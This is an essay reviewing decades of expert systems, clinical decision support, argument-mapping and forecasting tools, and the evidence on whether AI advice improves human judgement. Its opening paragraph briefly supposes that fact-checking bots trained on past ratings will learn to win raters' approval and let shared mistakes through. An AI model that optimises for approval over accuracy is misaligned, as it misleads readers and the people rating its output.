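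Bots, which X has allowed to write notes since 2025, could shorten the delay. A bot can draft a note within minutes, including for posts that no volunteer has written about. But people still rate the notes, so if bots wrote ten times as many drafts and volunteers had no more time, each draft would get a tenth of the attention. Bots trained on past ratings will also be good at winning approval. Requiring approval from both sides makes it hard for a partisan falsehood to get through, but it doesn't stop a mistake that both sides believe.

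## What expert systems and decision support did for professional judgement

Decades before language models, computer scientists built programs to give professionals specialist advice. Many of the best-documented ones were for doctors. Some reasoned roughly as well as specialists, but doctors hardly used them. Perhaps the programs were too clumsy, or good judgement needs experience that no program can pass on, or the programs themselves lacked wisdom, or nobody had much reason to use them.

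### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism. Specialists supplied MYCIN's knowledge as rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule in *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976), if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

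The program worked backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining:

1. To recommend a treatment, it had to establish whether the patient had an organism that needed treating.
2. One rule stated that organisms causing significant disease need treating, so it had to establish whether this organism was significant.
3. Another rule stated that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so it needed to know where the sample came from.
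4. No rule could supply that, so it asked the doctor.

Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is a rod (0.8) and less sure that it is aerobic (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three, 0.6, and multiplied it by the rule's own 0.8 to get 0.48. If a second rule pointed to the same family with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN combined the two numbers, *X* and *Y*, like this:

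*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*) = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74

In MYCIN's formula, each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. The formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so ten rules with a certainty of 0.3 each combine to give 0.97, even if several of them reflect the same fact. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* discusses this and other flaws. MYCIN's builders kept the method because the program still made good decisions. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended replacing it with a method based on probability theory.

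The builders also admit that many certainty factors mixed how likely something was with how much it mattered. In patients with burns, the rules gave extra weight to a bacterium called *Pseudomonas*, because it is often deadly and resists most common antibiotics. The specialists had decided in advance how far to risk an unnecessary drug to avoid missing an infection, which is partly a question of values. A doctor who saw only the final number couldn't tell how much of it was probability and how much caution.

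### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the treatments without knowing their sources or that one was a computer.

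| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where it missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 1 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to say that it did about as well as the specialists. The raters also disagreed a lot among themselves, and the specialist they rated lowest had covered the right organism in every case.

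The comparison left out two things that matter for judgement. It set MYCIN against doctors, but nobody compared doctors who had its advice with doctors who didn't. MYCIN also started from a written summary, so someone had already examined the patient and decided which details were worth recording. That takes much of the judgement that Aristotle thought came from experience.

### Why doctors never used it

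MYCIN's builders planned to try it on hospital wards but shelved it in 1978 without doing so. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that were already on another Stanford computer. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with their own choices of antibiotics, despite good evidence that doctors often chose badly, and so had no reason to consult MYCIN.

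Some of the other reasons had nothing to do with doctors. Two of the infection specialists were leaving Stanford, funding to add more medical knowledge was hard to get once MYCIN worked well, and the researchers wanted to move on to new problems in computer science. This supports the incentives view, though the incentives here were for researchers, who get more credit for building a new system than for maintaining an old one. Within five years, new antibiotics had made MYCIN's advice badly out of date.

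The same group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, around the clinic's routine. ONCOCIN helped doctors follow experimental chemotherapy plans. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data on screen instead of filling in the usual paper form. They could skip most of the questions and change the recommended treatment. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981, after about 30 minutes' training each.

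The better design deserves only part of the credit, because the group had also picked an easier problem. The treatment plans already existed as written documents, and the people who wrote them had done much of the judging, so a doctor using ONCOCIN mostly needed help applying a plan correctly.

### INTERNIST-1 and the Greek oracle

*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) observed that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. INTERNIST-1, begun by a University of Pittsburgh team in the early 1970s, instead tried to cover all of internal medicine. Its medical expert was Jack Myers, a famous diagnostician with a photographic memory. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, recounts its development in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010).

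Each disease had a profile of about 85 findings, and each finding had two scores. The first, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The second, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Fever scores 0 and 4 for alcoholic hepatitis, because many other illnesses also cause fever but most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have one. Volunteers read 50 to 250 articles to write each profile, which usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. Building and maintaining the profiles has taken about 50 person-years.

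Despite all this work, INTERNIST-1 couldn't properly represent how an illness had developed, which any doctor would notice. Pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours suggests appendicitis, while years of pain on the lower right that later spreads to the navel may be Crohn's disease. The program recorded almost the same findings for both. A colleague designed a richer system that would have handled time and severity, but Myers replied that he had already spent a decade on the profiles and did not have another century left.

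A single case took a user 60 to 90 minutes, so in the 1980s Miller and Myers turned the profiles into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for personal computers. A doctor could look up the typical findings of a disease in seconds, or enter a few puzzling symptoms and see what might connect them. A doctor who already suspected a diagnosis could use QMR to list the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were missing and what to check next.

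Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that their own ambitions and those of other early developers had helped to put doctors off. In the oracle model, the doctor enters everything about the patient, waits, and receives a diagnosis. But Miller points out that few doctors lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is hard, and that they need help only with the part they are stuck on. QMR moved from making the diagnosis for doctors to helping them make it. The complaint behind that change has lasted. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, quote someone who works on clinical systems as saying that doctors dislike explanations that amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

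QMR helped a little. In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 216 medical students, junior doctors and senior doctors, who worked first without a computer and then with QMR or a similar program. They listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases without the program and 45.4% with it, and students gained most. Everyone looked at the case a second time when using the program, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

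But QMR's sales faltered and it is no longer sold. Miller suspects that buyers had too little training. At medical conferences he had found that even very capable doctors couldn't use it productively after an hour's lecture, and needed to work through their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Engelbart would have expected them to need this training. Replacing the oracle with a set of tools did not solve the problem of getting doctors to use the system. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Cahan and Cimino, 2017) reported that specialists in internal medicine still made little use of diagnostic systems, about 60 years after the first ones. Simpler programs did better. *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Miller, 1994) noted that simple diagnostic systems were already widely used as a group, though no single one was.

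### Structured and unstructured decisions

Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton of MIT offered a way to explain this pattern in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). They borrowed three stages of a decision from the economist Herbert Simon: noticing a problem, working out the options, and choosing among them. A decision is structured if a company has a settled procedure for all three stages, and unstructured if it has no such procedure for any of them. Many decisions fall in between. Planning a research programme is unstructured, while reordering stock is structured, because a low count shows that there is a problem and a formula gives the quantity to order.

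Gorry and Scott Morton wanted "decision support system" to mean a system that helps with decisions that are at least partly unstructured. They thought companies had spent most of their computing effort on structured ones. They also expected the boundary between the two to move, as it had for stock control, which managers once did by judgement.

Wisdom matters most for the least structured problems. When the 15-year-old phones her aunt, nobody has a procedure for recognising what the real problem is, let alone for weighing her freedom against her safety. *Major Lessons from This Work* says MYCIN's method suits almost the opposite kind of problem. The answers should come from a fixed list (MYCIN had 120 organisms), the facts should be a single snapshot of the case, and a limited vocabulary should be enough to describe it.

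In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982), Pople, the computer scientist behind INTERNIST-1, noted that most diagnostic programs required the doctor to know already which set of diseases to choose between. But doctors usually need a consultant only when they can't tell what kind of problem they have.

### What the trials of decision support found

Most later systems were less ambitious. They reminded doctors about vaccinations, suggested doses and warned about drug interactions. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials. Clinicians' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it.

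| Type of system | Trials | Share that improved what clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 21 | 76% |
| Drug doses and prescribing | 29 | 66% |
| Managing a disease | 37 | 62% |
| Diagnosis | 10 | 40% |

Reminders, which involve the least judgement, did best, and diagnosis did worst. That fits Gorry and Scott Morton's distinction, but only ten trials tested diagnosis, and the systems differed in other ways. For example, a reminder appears by itself, while a doctor usually has to open a diagnostic program. Across all types, systems that prompted clinicians automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, against 47% for those that clinicians had to start themselves. Systems also succeeded in 74% of trials run by their own developers but only 28% of those run by others, so the overall success rate probably overstates how well they work.

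Only 52 of the trials measured effects on patients, and seven of them found an improvement. Many were too small to detect one.

*Computerised Clinical Decision Support Systems and Absolute Improvements in Care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. Results varied widely, and gains were 10 points or more in the best quarter of studies. In the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target, the typical gain was 0.3 points.

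Reaching an extra 58 patients is worthwhile if the reminder costs almost nothing. But a doctor who gives a forgotten vaccination after a reminder hasn't become a better judge, because the doctor already agreed that the patient should have it. These trials also mostly measured care while the system was running, so they can't show what clinicians would do without it.

In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They were often right to do so. If a doctor sees 100 alerts a week and only five matter, the doctor is right to dismiss the other 95, but doing so creates a habit that is dangerous when one of the five appears. Ackoff had seen the same problem in companies whose managers received more reports than they could read.

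### Formulas against experts

Statistical formulas are much simpler than any of these programs and have a better record. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with those of formulas that used the same sort of information. The formulas usually did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

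Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula often works, such as putting a few relevant facts on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights. For example, one could predict how graduate students will do by adding their standardised grades and test scores. Dawes thought experts were good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. A formula also gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a person's answer may depend on the previous case or on how tired they are. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that rules of thumb can do well because they focus on the most relevant information, which makes them less likely to fit chance patterns in past cases.

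Meehl gave an example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts find such exceptions too often. If they overrule the formula whenever a case seems special, they usually add more errors than they correct.

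Recognising a real exception and admitting that most cases aren't exceptions are both kinds of wisdom. But all of these comparisons needed an outcome to check against. A formula may well estimate a prisoner's chance of reoffending more accurately than the parole board, but it can't determine whether a 20% chance is a good enough reason to keep someone in prison. It would be sensible to use the formula for the estimate and leave the rest to the board, which would then have more time to discuss it.

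People don't readily accept that division. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, using facts from their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how each turned out. Then everyone chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than the model's.

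This aversion has limits. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. If doctors are similar, the professionals expert systems were meant for may have been among the hardest people to persuade. QMR's more modest design then makes sense, because it left doctors in control.

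### What held these systems back

The best-supported explanation for these systems' limited success is that they fit poorly into professionals' work. MYCIN's builders gave this as a main reason for not trying the program on wards, INTERNIST-1 took over an hour per case, and systems that appeared at the right moment did better in trials. But good fit mainly gets people to use a system, and even the reminders that fitted best had little measurable effect on patients.

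Hand-written rules were the main limit on what the programs could do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. That would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before. A doctor would know to replace the fluids, but MYCIN had no rules about that and no way to detect the omission. Johnson and colleagues worry that machines will fail to recognize their own ignorance in this way. The rules also had to be updated by hand, and few people would pay for that.

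Ignored alerts were a serious problem for later systems, but not for MYCIN or INTERNIST-1, which doctors had to choose to consult. The evidence that liability kept such systems out of use is weaker than commonly thought. Yu and colleagues listed legal questions among those still to be answered, but MYCIN's builders don't include them in their reasons for shelving it. Fear of lawsuits may still have discouraged hospitals and companies that never tried such a system.

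The kind of problem explains where computers succeeded. It is harder to say that they failed at unstructured decisions, because hardly anyone tested them on one in a trial. Researchers studied antibiotics and vaccinations partly because they could tell whether the answer was right.

Language models remove some of these obstacles. MYCIN's builders chose backward chaining largely so that the program could use short questions and would not have to interpret English. As a result, a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the question about it. A doctor can now describe the patient in ordinary sentences, and a model connected to the hospital's records can retrieve the laboratory results. Nobody has to spend weeks writing a profile of each disease. Models are also trained on text about dehydration, so they would not fail on McCarthy's example. Their training data still becomes outdated,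 but they can look up recent guidelines.

The other obstacles remain. Models can produce warnings more easily than any earlier system, which could make alert fatigue worse, though they could also reduce it by filtering out irrelevant warnings. Legal responsibility for bad advice is still unsettled. Doctors who are satisfied with their own choices still have little reason to ask for advice, and fluent answers to every question could easily lead those who do ask to treat the system as an oracle again. Clinicians can at least discuss an unstructured problem with a model, which they could not do with MYCIN, and they have begun to use models for hard cases.

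A doctor who typed "WHY" during a consultation with MYCIN could see the rule that had produced the program's question and trace the chain of reasoning behind it. The rule might be wrong, but it was the one the program used. A language model's explanation is much more readable but worse in one respect, because the doctor has no guarantee that it describes how the model reached its answer.

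## What software for group reasoning achieved before language models

While expert systems mostly advised one professional at a time, other engineers in the same decades built software to help groups think together. The most ambitious early example was NLS (short for "oN-Line System"), which Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute built to put his theory of augmentation into practice.

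### What NLS could do

Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about 1,000 people in San Francisco in December 1968. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future*, he sorted a shopping list into categories and clicked on places on a map to open lists of errands. He then worked on a document with a colleague who was in the laboratory 30 miles away and whose face appeared on the screen. Victor (2013), in *A few words on Doug Engelbart*, points out that each man had his own pointer, because Engelbart had designed the whole system for shared work. Later designers built computers for a single user and added screen sharing afterwards.

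The part of NLS most relevant to group judgement was the Journal, which the laboratory began using around 1970. Anyone could submit a message or document, which got a permanent number so that others could link replies to it. In principle, a group could trace a decision back through the arguments that led to it. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) reports more than 30,000 entries in five years. Staff found the Journal good for spreading news and discussing half-formed ideas, but Bardini and Friedewald doubt that it ever became the planning tool its designers intended. There seems to be no study of whether the laboratory made better decisions with it.

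The laboratory's staff used NLS most heavily. In the early 1970s, it also became available over the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that preceded the internet. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf, quoted by the Doug Engelbart Institute, used NLS heavily to write and share documents, and says the first complete draft of one of the internet's basic protocols was written on it. But Bardini and Friedewald say the mail and Journal features never spread beyond the laboratory, because simpler mail programs were available. Both accounts could be right if outsiders adopted the writing tools but ignored the method of working that came with them.

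### Ignored, or heard and not followed

The main funder was ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bardini and Friedewald say it stopped paying in 1974. Engelbart, in his own history, published with *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, says the money lasted until 1977 but increasingly paid for other people's goals after 1974. In 1977 the institute transferred NLS to Tymshare, a computer services company, which sold it under the name Augment.

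Some writers blame this decline on people who wouldn't listen. Foremski, in *The Shocking Truth About Doug Engelbart*, quotes Engelbart as saying in 2005 that he had not been able "to engage anybody in a dialogue". Foremski also blames the fashion for self-sufficient personal computers, which made a system based on large shared machines look outdated. Bernstein disagrees, saying that in his experience everyone took Engelbart very seriously, but the proposal made people uncomfortable. Bernstein never heard Engelbart address what would happen to people who were less augmented.

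The record mostly supports Bernstein. ARPA, NASA and the Air Force had funded Engelbart for years, the audience at his 1968 demonstration gave him a standing ovation, and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto hired many of his best engineers. But engineers who had attended the demonstration later said it awed them but had nothing to do with their jobs.

The laboratory also misjudged its users. It had volunteered to run the ARPANET's information centre, which Engelbart hoped would draw people into NLS, but most users just wanted a library. Richard Watson, one of his managers, wrote in 1973 that the centre often had to see users' needs in terms of NLS, and so sometimes failed to meet their real needs. Engelbart sent trainers to build communities of users, but the funders took this as a sign that the system was too hard to use. The controls probably weren't the main difficulty, since Engelbart's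 six-year-old children learned the code for the five-finger keyset in less than a week.

The laboratory's own experience also suggests that good tools are not enough. Its staff were probably the best-equipped group in the world for reasoning together, but they couldn't settle their own goals. In 1972, to improve how they worked together, Engelbart put them all into discussion groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week. Staff complained that he developed ideas alone and then surprised everyone with them. A consultant found a "largely unacknowledged clash of personal values systems".

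### Mapping a dispute

A narrower approach was to give groups a fixed format for arguments. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which has three elements: questions, positions that answer them, and arguments for or against each position. Suppose the mother of the 15-year-old who wants to leave home disagrees with the girl's aunt. Part of their map might look like this:

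- **Question:** Where should the girl live until the end of term?
  - **Position:** At home.
    - For: She would keep her routine before her exams.
    - Against: She and her mother quarrel every night.
  - **Position:** With her grandmother.
    - For: The arrangement is easy to reverse.
    - Against: The journey to school takes an hour.
- **Question:** Why does she want to leave?
  - **Position:** She wants more freedom.
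  - **Position:** She is afraid of someone at home.

The journey appears only once on the map, even though the mother might bring it up five times in conversation. The map also makes it obvious that nobody has answered the second question, whose answer could outweigh every argument above it. Noticing this is part of wisdom, but the map doesn't help them decide how many quarrels are worth an hour's journey.

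In the 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS, a program that displayed such maps as diagrams. They hoped software designers would record their reasons as they worked, so that people who later changed the software would understand it. According to *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (Conklin, Selvin and colleagues, 2003), this mostly failed because users had to split their ideas into separate boxes and label each one, often before they knew what they thought, and the results were hard to rearrange. A trial in industry had limited success, but people elsewhere in the organisation resisted reading the maps. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) reached a similar conclusion: "Argumentation does not naturally serve design; it must be made to do so." QuestMap, a commercial program based on the same format, eventually failed in the market, although Conklin and colleagues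 mention one case of use that lasted 11 years.

Conklin and colleagues responded by giving the work to a specialist. With their next system, Compendium, a trained facilitator drew the map on a projected screen while the group talked, so nobody else had to learn the format. Facilitators used this approach on more than 60 projects in ten years, and reported that people listened more carefully and that disagreements became less personal. These reports are encouraging, but the facilitators were judging their own meetings, and a good facilitator with a whiteboard might have achieved much the same. Facilitators also still had to learn the method, and needed three to six months to become experts.

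Mark Klein of MIT wanted to use argument maps with much larger groups. According to Participedia, ordinary forums scatter and repeat related points across many threads, so Klein's Deliberatorium has users add each point to a shared map. He first tried it on a large scale with 220 master's students in Naples, as reported by the Management Innovation eXchange. Klein, Spada and Paulson later tested it against a comment forum, with supporters of a political party who were proposing electoral law reforms. In *The medium is the message*, Klein and Majdoubi found half as many highly toxic posts in structured discussions, although a more polite discussion could still end in a bad decision. They think the structure removes an incentive for toxic posting, which makes sense because an insult may attract replies in a thread but has no obvious place on a map.

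The best evidence for argument mapping comes from teaching. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*, studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments from philosophy papers. On logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, the students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. Markers who didn't know which group each student was in also rated the seminar students' essays higher. The students therefore seem to have learned something they could apply to ordinary texts. But the study wasn't randomized, and the seminar students also got detailed individual feedback every week, so the mapping may explain only part of the improvement.

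### Software for meetings

From the 1980s, companies also tried group support systems, which let everyone in a meeting type ideas at the same time, often anonymously, then sort and vote on them. The systems were meant to stop senior or talkative people from dominating. In a field study at an IBM site, Nunamaker, Vogel and colleagues found that the systems saved 56% of the working hours and left users more satisfied (*Group support systems in practice*).

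Reviews of many experiments are less positive. Poppy McLeod (1992) combined the results of the early experiments. Dennis, Wixom and Vandenberg (2001) studied when the systems helped, and Boris Baltes, Marcus Dickson and colleagues (2002) compared groups communicating by computer with groups meeting face to face.

| | Decision quality | Time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeod | Better | Longer | Lower |
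| Dennis and colleagues | Better if the system suited the task | Shorter with training or a facilitator | Higher with training or a facilitator |
| Baltes, Dickson and colleagues | Worse | Longer | Lower |

The reviews disagree partly because they cover different tools and groups. Many of the groups in the last review only exchanged typed messages, which removes tone of voice without adding useful structure. The IBM meetings had facilitators and real problems to solve, while most laboratory groups were students who had just met. Dennis and colleagues' result seems the most useful because it explains both the good and the bad outcomes. It is also similar to Engelbart's view that tools and methods have to develop together.

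### The Good Judgment Project

The clearest success was in forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. It won the tournament, and *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

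The project improved forecasts in several ways:

- Training: Volunteers took a short course on probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that it took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control condition.
- Teaming: Some volunteers worked in online teams, where they shared information and questioned each other's reasons. Tetlock and Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals after the first year.
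- Tracking: The project put the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams together.
- Aggregation: Statisticians combined the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records.

The statisticians also pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. Suppose many people each have a different piece of evidence, and each says 70%. Together they know more than any one of them, so the group should be more confident than 70%. One formula for an average forecast *p* is:

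adjusted forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If everyone had read the same newspaper article, this adjustment would only make the group overconfident, so the statisticians had to choose *a* by checking past forecasts against results.

At the end of the first year, the best forecasters had a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. The project's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions these equal 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used earlier. The gap grew in later years, even though any group chosen for its good scores will include some lucky people, whose later results should be worse. It probably grew partly because superforecasters now had excellent teammates.

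The training result is the most relevant to whether people became wiser. Volunteers took the course once and then made forecasts for months without it, so at least part of the benefit came from what they had learned. The teaming and aggregation results are evidence about groups, and a statistical formula can improve a group's forecast without any member learning anything. All these results depended on questions that had clear answers fairly soon.

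### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies let employees bet on future events, usually with play money or small prizes. A contract might pay $1 if a product launches by 1 June. If it trades at 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance that the product will launch by then. An engineer who knows about a serious bug can profit by selling, without having to tell the boss about it in a meeting.

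These markets often beat the companies' other forecasts. Chen and Plott (2002) found that small markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts in six of eight cases. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) found that markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company had an average squared error up to 25% lower than that of experts' forecasts. Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, but the markets' errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

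Asking people directly for probabilities can produce better forecasts than a prediction market. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the IARPA tournament to trade or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than teams' forecasts after statisticians had weighted and adjusted those forecasts.

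Despite this record, few companies made prediction markets a lasting part of their decisions. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to develop the idea, thinks they threaten managers. A manager whose project is late can usually say that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but not if the company's own market had shown a 30% chance of success for months. A senior executive who has already promised the launch to investors may not want such an estimate to exist.

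This explanation fits Ackoff's department store, where each manager acted sensibly given how the company judged them. But it rests mostly on the accounts of people who ran markets, and more ordinary explanations are possible. Trading takes time away from work, interest fades, and the employee who championed the market moves to another job. Many markets also weren't used in any decision, so their accuracy mattered little to the company. Google closed its first market, but employees started another in 2020, so managers' hostility is not always decisive.

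### Structured analysis for intelligence

Intelligence analysts also have to explain their conclusions, which forecasting scores don't measure. Many learn structured techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use this technique or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to see only what one expects to see, and signs that it could increase errors. The analysts who used it also skipped some of the steps.

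IARPA's CREATE programme funded four university teams to combine structured techniques with group work and software. One system, BARD, helped small groups build a diagram of causes and probabilities, and then calculated what the evidence implied. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 teams using BARD with 58 people working alone with ordinary office software on three reasoning problems. The BARD teams did much better on all three, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

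These effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams using BARD with individuals working without it, so it can't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of having colleagues. The test problems also had correct numerical answers by design. Real analysts may disagree about which causes belong in the diagram, and BARD's calculations can't resolve that disagreement.

### Much work for little thought

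In the 2020s, many people tried to improve their thinking with note-taking apps such as Roam Research, which let users link their notes together. Appleton's *Tools for Thought* describes how that phrase became a marketing category, with a promise that insight would emerge from the connected notes. Gwern's *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure* argues that this rarely happened, because users had to file, link and update everything themselves and most had no use for the result. He makes an exception for people who write a great deal and will draw on their notes for decades.

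Filing notes in an app saves time overall only for people who reuse many of them. As a rough calculation, suppose someone spends a minute filing each of 1,000 notes, almost 17 hours in all, and each note they reuse saves ten minutes. If they reuse 20, they save just over three hours. A historian who reuses 200 saves 33 hours, about twice the filing time.

The calculation leaves out anything a person learns by writing the notes. Belshaw, in *Note taking tools and processes*, says that writing his newsletter forces him to read what he has bookmarked and make sense of it. This complicates Gwern's remedy, an AI that finds connections and proposes edits for the user to approve in batches. Few people would miss the filing that such a system could take over, but if it also makes the connections, the user may end up with better notes and fewer ideas of their own.

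Gwern's diagnosis fits argument mapping well. People stopped using gIBIS because the work came immediately, while the benefits came later, if at all, and often went to someone else. Jonathan Grudin argued in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988) that software for cooperative work often requires extra work from people who get nothing from it. For example, a designer who records her reasons mainly helps whoever has to repair the software in five years. The problem was therefore partly one of incentives, and a company could have solved some of it by rewarding her for good records.

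The diagnosis doesn't fit prediction markets, where a trade takes a minute and the forecasts were good. Incentives explain their failure better. The diagnosis also doesn't fit the forecasting tournament, whose volunteers did a lot of work for very little money. They received scores, and many apparently enjoyed trying to improve them.

Habit is the other common explanation. Engelbart thought people's customs, skills and ways of organising were much harder to change than their tools, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity*. Conklin and colleagues similarly compare learning to think in maps to learning a new language. Habit surely slowed the adoption of these tools, but people quickly changed their habits for email and spreadsheets, which were useful from the first day. Habit seems to be a barrier mainly when a tool's benefits are slow or uncertain.

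### The tools that lasted

Much of what people saw in 1968 is now part of ordinary office work, including word processing, links, shared documents and the mouse. These tools are useful to one person straight away, without anyone having to agree on a method of reasoning first. That probably helped them spread, but people can also use them without reasoning any better. Bernstein complains that people have tended to use computers to dress up their work and impress managers rather than to learn and think more.

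More demanding tools have survived where someone other than the user handles the structure. Facilitators did this for Compendium, and forecasting platforms score and average their users' forecasts. Stanford University's online deliberation platform, which supports moderated discussions between members of the public, has run since 2018. By December 2025 more than 30,000 people had taken part, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). The organisers choose the topic and format, so participants only have to join the discussion and answer surveys before and after it. The surveys at least let researchers see whether anyone changed their mind.

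## Whether people judge better with an AI adviser

Doctors never used MYCIN on their wards, and few groups kept up their argument maps, partly because these tools took a lot of work before they became useful. Anyone can now get advice from a language model by writing one sentence, but it is hard to know when to follow that advice.

### How a person and an AI can beat both

Suppose a dermatologist and an AI each look at photographs of the same 100 moles and say whether each one is cancerous:

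| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 58 | 12 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 22 | 8 |

Suppose a dermatologist and an AI each judge the same 100 moles. The dermatologist gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Both are wrong about eight of the moles, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 92. They achieve complementarity if the dermatologist, after seeing the AI's answers, gets more than 80, which is more than either gets alone.

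They agree about 66 moles, so her score depends on what she does about the other 34. If she followed the AI every time, she would score 80. Each time she overrides it, she gains a point or loses one:

final score = 80 + correct overrides − wrong overrides

She can make at most 12 correct overrides but as many as 22 wrong ones. So she beats the AI only if she can tell fairly well which disagreements she is right about.

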